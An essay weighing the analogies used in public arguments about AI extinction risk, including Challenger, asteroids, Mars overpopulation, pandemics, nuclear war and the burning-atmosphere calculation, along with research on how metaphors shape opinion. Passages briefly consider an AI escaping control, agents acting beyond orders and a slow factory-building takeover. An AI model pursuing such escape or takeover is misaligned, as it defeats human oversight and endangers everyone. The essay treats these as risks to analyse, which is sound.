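Huw Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which doesn't mention supernovae, in response to public dismissals of AI risk. His main target is a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial called talk of extinction fearmongering and a magician's trick that drew attention away from the real issues. A week later the *Washington Post* called the danger purely hypothetical and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research.

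Price answers with comparisons of his own. The captain of the *Titanic* had warnings about icebergs but did not slow down. Six months before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the seals for its booster rockets, predicted a catastrophe in a memo. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours for a delay. Their managers agreed at first, but a NASA official asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The managers then overruled the engineers, and all seven crew members died.

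AI is meant to resemble Challenger in that people in charge are brushing aside experts who warn of a disaster. Price admits the match is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, and NASA had an established procedure for weighing its advice. Another difference helps the sceptics. The engineers had data on how the seals behaved in the cold and a forecast of the temperature, so they could say which part would fail and on which day. AI researchers who fear extinction can't make such a specific prediction, and many of their colleagues disagree with them.

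Price chose two cases in which the warnings were right. Someone could answer with the warning about polywater, which was supposed to convert the oceans but turned out not to exist. The comparison with Challenger is a good reason to listen to experts who warn of a disaster rather than ridicule them, but it can't show that these particular experts are right.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem was too remote to work on. Russell points out that the comparison also assumes nobody is working to bring the problem about. Mars will not become crowded any time soon because nobody is moving billions of people there, but companies were already spending heavily on making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be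 a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Ng's joke depended on a project that nobody was attempting. Russell was right that AI is different in this respect, and since he wrote, several companies have openly made superintelligence their goal, though they may not succeed.

A threat's being decades away is also a poor reason, by itself, to wait. Russell imagines that astronomers discover a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, and asks whether we would wait until 2068 to act. *Munk AI debate* uses a similar example, a giant meteor due in 2123, to argue that a threat can be existential even if it is a century away. For asteroids there is a clear physical reason to start early. Changing an asteroid's speed by about one centimetre per second can be enough to make it miss the Earth ten years later, but with only one year's warning the push has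 to be about ten times as strong.

But Russell's asteroid has a known date and is certain to hit unless somebody acts. Neither is true of the danger from AI, so his example answers Ng's point about distance but doesn't show that the two dangers are alike in other ways. Early work may also be less useful for AI. An asteroid in 2068 will obey the same laws of motion as it does today, whereas researchers who started on AI safety in 2015 had to guess what kind of system they would be dealing with, and some of their work did not fit the language models that arrived later. The value of early work depends on how much of it would apply to any design.

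Ng later gave a different reason in *Existential Risk?*, which he wrote after the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a statement about extinction in May 2023. He wrote that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. This objection is about mechanism, so comparisons with asteroids can't answer it.

### LeCun's asteroid

According to New Humanist, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI is less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid is. The probability this implies depends on the size of the asteroid. Asteroids like the one that shattered windows across the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 arrive every few decades, whereas one as large as the object that killed the dinosaurs hits about once in 100 million years. LeCun was talking about human extinction, so the fair comparison is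 with the large kind, which has about a 1 in a million chance of hitting in a given century.

The true figure for this century is even lower, for the same reason as with supernovae. Astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids whose orbits come near the Earth, and none of them is due to hit us in the next hundred years. Taken literally, LeCun's comparison puts the risk from AI well below 1 in a million, which is thousands of times lower than the superforecasters' estimate. The figure for asteroids rests on crater counts and telescope surveys, and there is no comparable evidence for such a low figure for AI.

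LeCun told Axios in 2026 that any guess about the probability of doom from AI is a wild one, but that it was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". By that standard, his earlier comparison with asteroids is also a wild guess. The comparison with nuclear war is a much weaker claim than the one with asteroids. Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. Someone who thinks a large nuclear war has a 10 per cent chance this century could agree with LeCun and still put the risk of extinction from AI at 1 per cent, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives.

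LeCun also argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that AI will have no urge to preserve itself unless someone builds one in. If he is right about both, the risk is much lower than many people fear. But both claims have to be judged on evidence about AI, which the asteroid comparison doesn't provide.

### One danger among many

A third way to use cosmic disasters is to list AI alongside them. In *AI could possibly end humanity* (September 2026), the New York Times reporters Broad and Metz listed killer asteroids, pandemics, thermonuclear war, climate change, eruptions from the Sun, ecological collapse and a sudden ice age, and called AI "merely the latest" such threat. They said the real problem was that people find it hard to put threats in perspective. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told them that we tolerate familiar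 risks and fear new ones. For example, people fear flying more than driving, although driving is more dangerous.

Hammitt can say that people misjudge the risk of flying because investigators have counted the deaths on roads and in aircraft. There is no such count for AI, so we can't tell whether people fear it too much or too little. New dangers seem frightening partly because they are new, whether or not they turn out to be real.

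The list also mixes very different dangers. The most powerful solar storm on record, in 1859, disrupted telegraph lines. A similar one today could cause disastrously long power cuts, but it would not end the species. NASA puts the chance of an asteroid impact that threatens humanity this century at essentially zero. Broad and Metz call the threat of pandemics "low, if not zero" but then give Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, which is not low. That estimate was for engineered pandemics, and his estimate for natural ones was about 1 in 10,000. They leave out his estimate for AI, which was 1 in 10. Ord's numbers are only his own judgement, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. Even so, a reader who saw all of them could not conclude that AI is just another item on the list.

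In their most interesting example, Broad and Metz report that a single gallon of anthrax, suitably distributed, could end human life, and that fear of retaliation has kept hostile states from using it. Distributing it would be most of the difficulty, since anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another and would have to reach the lungs of eight billion people separately. Deterrence works only on someone who makes a deliberate choice and has something to lose. It might restrain a government tempted to use AI as a weapon, but it would not prevent an accident, and nobody knows whether it would restrain an AI that had escaped control.

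The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the same reporters that he would worry far more about a virus escaping from a laboratory than about an AI doing so. This is reasonable for now, but the two dangers are connected, because one of the main fears about AI is that it will help someone make such a virus.

The Japan Times (2023) published a column meant to reassure readers that AI is "no more dangerous than" supervolcanoes, stray asteroids or nuclear war. On Ord's figures, nuclear war is ten times as dangerous as supervolcanoes and a thousand times as dangerous as asteroids, so the comparison gives little idea of how dangerous AI is. The writer seems to have meant only that people already live with several remote threats and can live with another. They can, but living with several risks is no reason to accept another, because each one adds to the total danger.

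### The burning atmosphere again

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski used the fear of a burning atmosphere to make two different points in his talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He opened with the physicists who had to check whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the air. He called this a legitimate concern and compared it with the fear that an AI might improve itself in a runaway reaction. The physicists could be confident, he said, because the laws governing nuclear reactions were fairly well understood.

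The shared property here is a process that feeds itself, and the comparison is fair as long as it only raises the question. LA-602 compares two energy rates, but nobody can yet write down anything similar for an AI that improves itself. Cegłowski added that the physicists had evidently been right, since his audience was alive to attend a conference. They were right, but the audience's survival doesn't show that their reasoning was sound, because people would also have survived a reckless gamble that succeeded.

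Near the end of the talk he used the story to argue that fear of superintelligence distracts people. He compared it to the scientists thinking only about the atmosphere and forgetting that they were making nuclear weapons. But a few theorists did the calculation while thousands of other people built the bomb, and some of the same scientists campaigned for international control of it after the war. The history is therefore an example of people thinking about a remote danger and an immediate one at the same time.

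Cegłowski also argues that the more intelligent side can lose, citing the Australian soldiers with machine guns who failed in 1932 to wipe out the emus that were ruining farmers' crops. But the soldiers gave up after a few weeks because the campaign was not worth the trouble. Early in the nineteenth century, people drove the smaller kinds of emu on King Island and Kangaroo Island to extinction. The outcomes depended on how much people wanted from the land and whether the birds had anywhere to go, as well as on intelligence.

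Cegłowski also compares our understanding of the mind with alchemy, whose practitioners worked hard and asked good questions but lacked the key ideas. The comparison plausibly describes our ignorance, but it gives no reason to feel safe. As he says, physicists eventually did turn one element into another, and used the discovery to make a metal that can destroy a city.

### Comparisons that raise alarm

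The same test applies to comparisons meant to frighten people. Fortune (2023) reports that Elon Musk said AI would hit people "like an asteroid", presumably meaning that its impact would be sudden and enormous. But an asteroid arrives whatever anyone does, whereas people build AI and companies can make money by advancing it. People who take the comparison seriously might conclude that they can only prepare for the impact, when they could also slow or change what they are building.

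The most influential comparison of this kind is the Center for AI Safety's statement of 30 May 2023. Its signatories, who included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...".

Pandemics and nuclear war are much better comparisons for AI than supernovae. People's choices affect all three dangers, the record of natural events doesn't limit how bad they could get, and governments can do something about each. If the signatories meant only that AI deserves the same kind of official attention as pandemics and nuclear war, the comparison holds.

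The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war fails as a claim about evidence. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, and two atomic bombs destroyed two cities, so we know such disasters can happen. AI has caused no comparable disaster. The statement also sets *extinction* from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war in general, neither of which has come close to killing everyone. A reader could easily conclude that extinction from AI is as well established as the next influenza pandemic. The remedies differ too. Inspectors can count warheads and measure uranium, but a computer program is harder to track because a copy fits on a disk. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is also something millions of people use every day, and they would lose something if governments restricted it.

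*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology rather than from the technology itself. Nuclear weapons fit this description because a bomb does nothing until somebody gives an order. AI fits it only in part, because an AI agent can take many steps that nobody ordered.

In The Irish Times, Véliz likens AI executives to the bankers of 2008, who risked other people's livelihoods more than their own. The comparison works well for lost jobs or a damaged internet, but less well for extinction, because the executives would die too. Véliz answers that their fortunes and bunkers may lead them to believe they are safer than they are.

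Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, accepts that superintelligence is possible but rejects the comparison between humanity and a beginner facing a chess grandmaster. A chess player can move a piece across the board at once, but anyone who wants to cover the Earth with factories has to mine the metal, ship it and keep the work secret. Kaveh is right that intelligence doesn't remove these delays. They make a takeover as early as 2030 less plausible, but they are a weaker argument against a slow takeover in which people build the factories themselves because it is profitable.

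### Can AI save us from asteroids?

Some writers cite cosmic disasters to argue that AI will make us safer. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the usual warnings become much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". AI might help prevent an asteroid strike, runaway climate change or mass starvation, so holding it back could leave us without the tools we need.

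This is Hansson's test of alternative effects, which has to use numbers where they exist. Even if AI removed the entire risk from asteroids, it would save humanity from a risk of about 1 in a million per century. That could not make up for a risk from AI of even 1 in 100,000. People may also not need superintelligence to deflect asteroids. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes.

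Persuasion's argument about disease is stronger. AI could help to design a deadly virus, but it could also help to develop a vaccine against it, and the risk from pandemics is large enough for this to matter. Whether the two effects cancel out depends on details that no comparison can settle, such as whether laboratories and factories can get a vaccine to people before the virus reaches them.

### Do comparisons change what people think?

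In 2023 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas published a review of 55 metaphors for AI, sorted by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how we relate to it, what it is for or what effects it will have. He also described disputes over internet law in which the choice of analogy influenced the rules. Officials who think of AI as a weapon, for example, will consider treaties and inspections, while those who think of it as a consumer product will consider safety standards and compensation. Maas warned against adopting an analogy without examining its implications, but he did not conclude that people should stop using analogies, which would hardly be possible with a new technology.

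A review of this kind can't measure how much difference a metaphor makes, and experiments on other subjects have given mixed results. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report about crime in an imaginary city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher policing than those who read that it was a "virus". Gerard Steen and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2014, adding versions of the report without a metaphor, and found no such effect.

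Critics of extinction warnings argue that these warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, writes that a constant focus on such "fantasies" has made matters worse. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London. He says that if we build regulations around a future fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies".

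Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this idea in a 2025 paper. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose their analysis after seeing the results. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its present effects on society or about its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers from AI.

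The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

These results count against the claim that frightening stories make ordinary readers forget about bias, lost jobs or disinformation. But the participants read only a few headlines and answered questions straight away, so the experiments can't show what years of such stories would do. New Humanist reports that the share of Britons who named AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023, but a poll can't show what caused the rise.

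Hoes and Gilardi also measured worry, and people can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. Stilgoe is concerned with regulation, where time and money are limited. A parliamentary committee that spends a year on superintelligence has a year less for everything else, even if all its members still worry about lost jobs. Finding out whether the warnings divert time and money from other problems would require comparing what committees, newspapers and funders did after the warnings with what they would otherwise have done.
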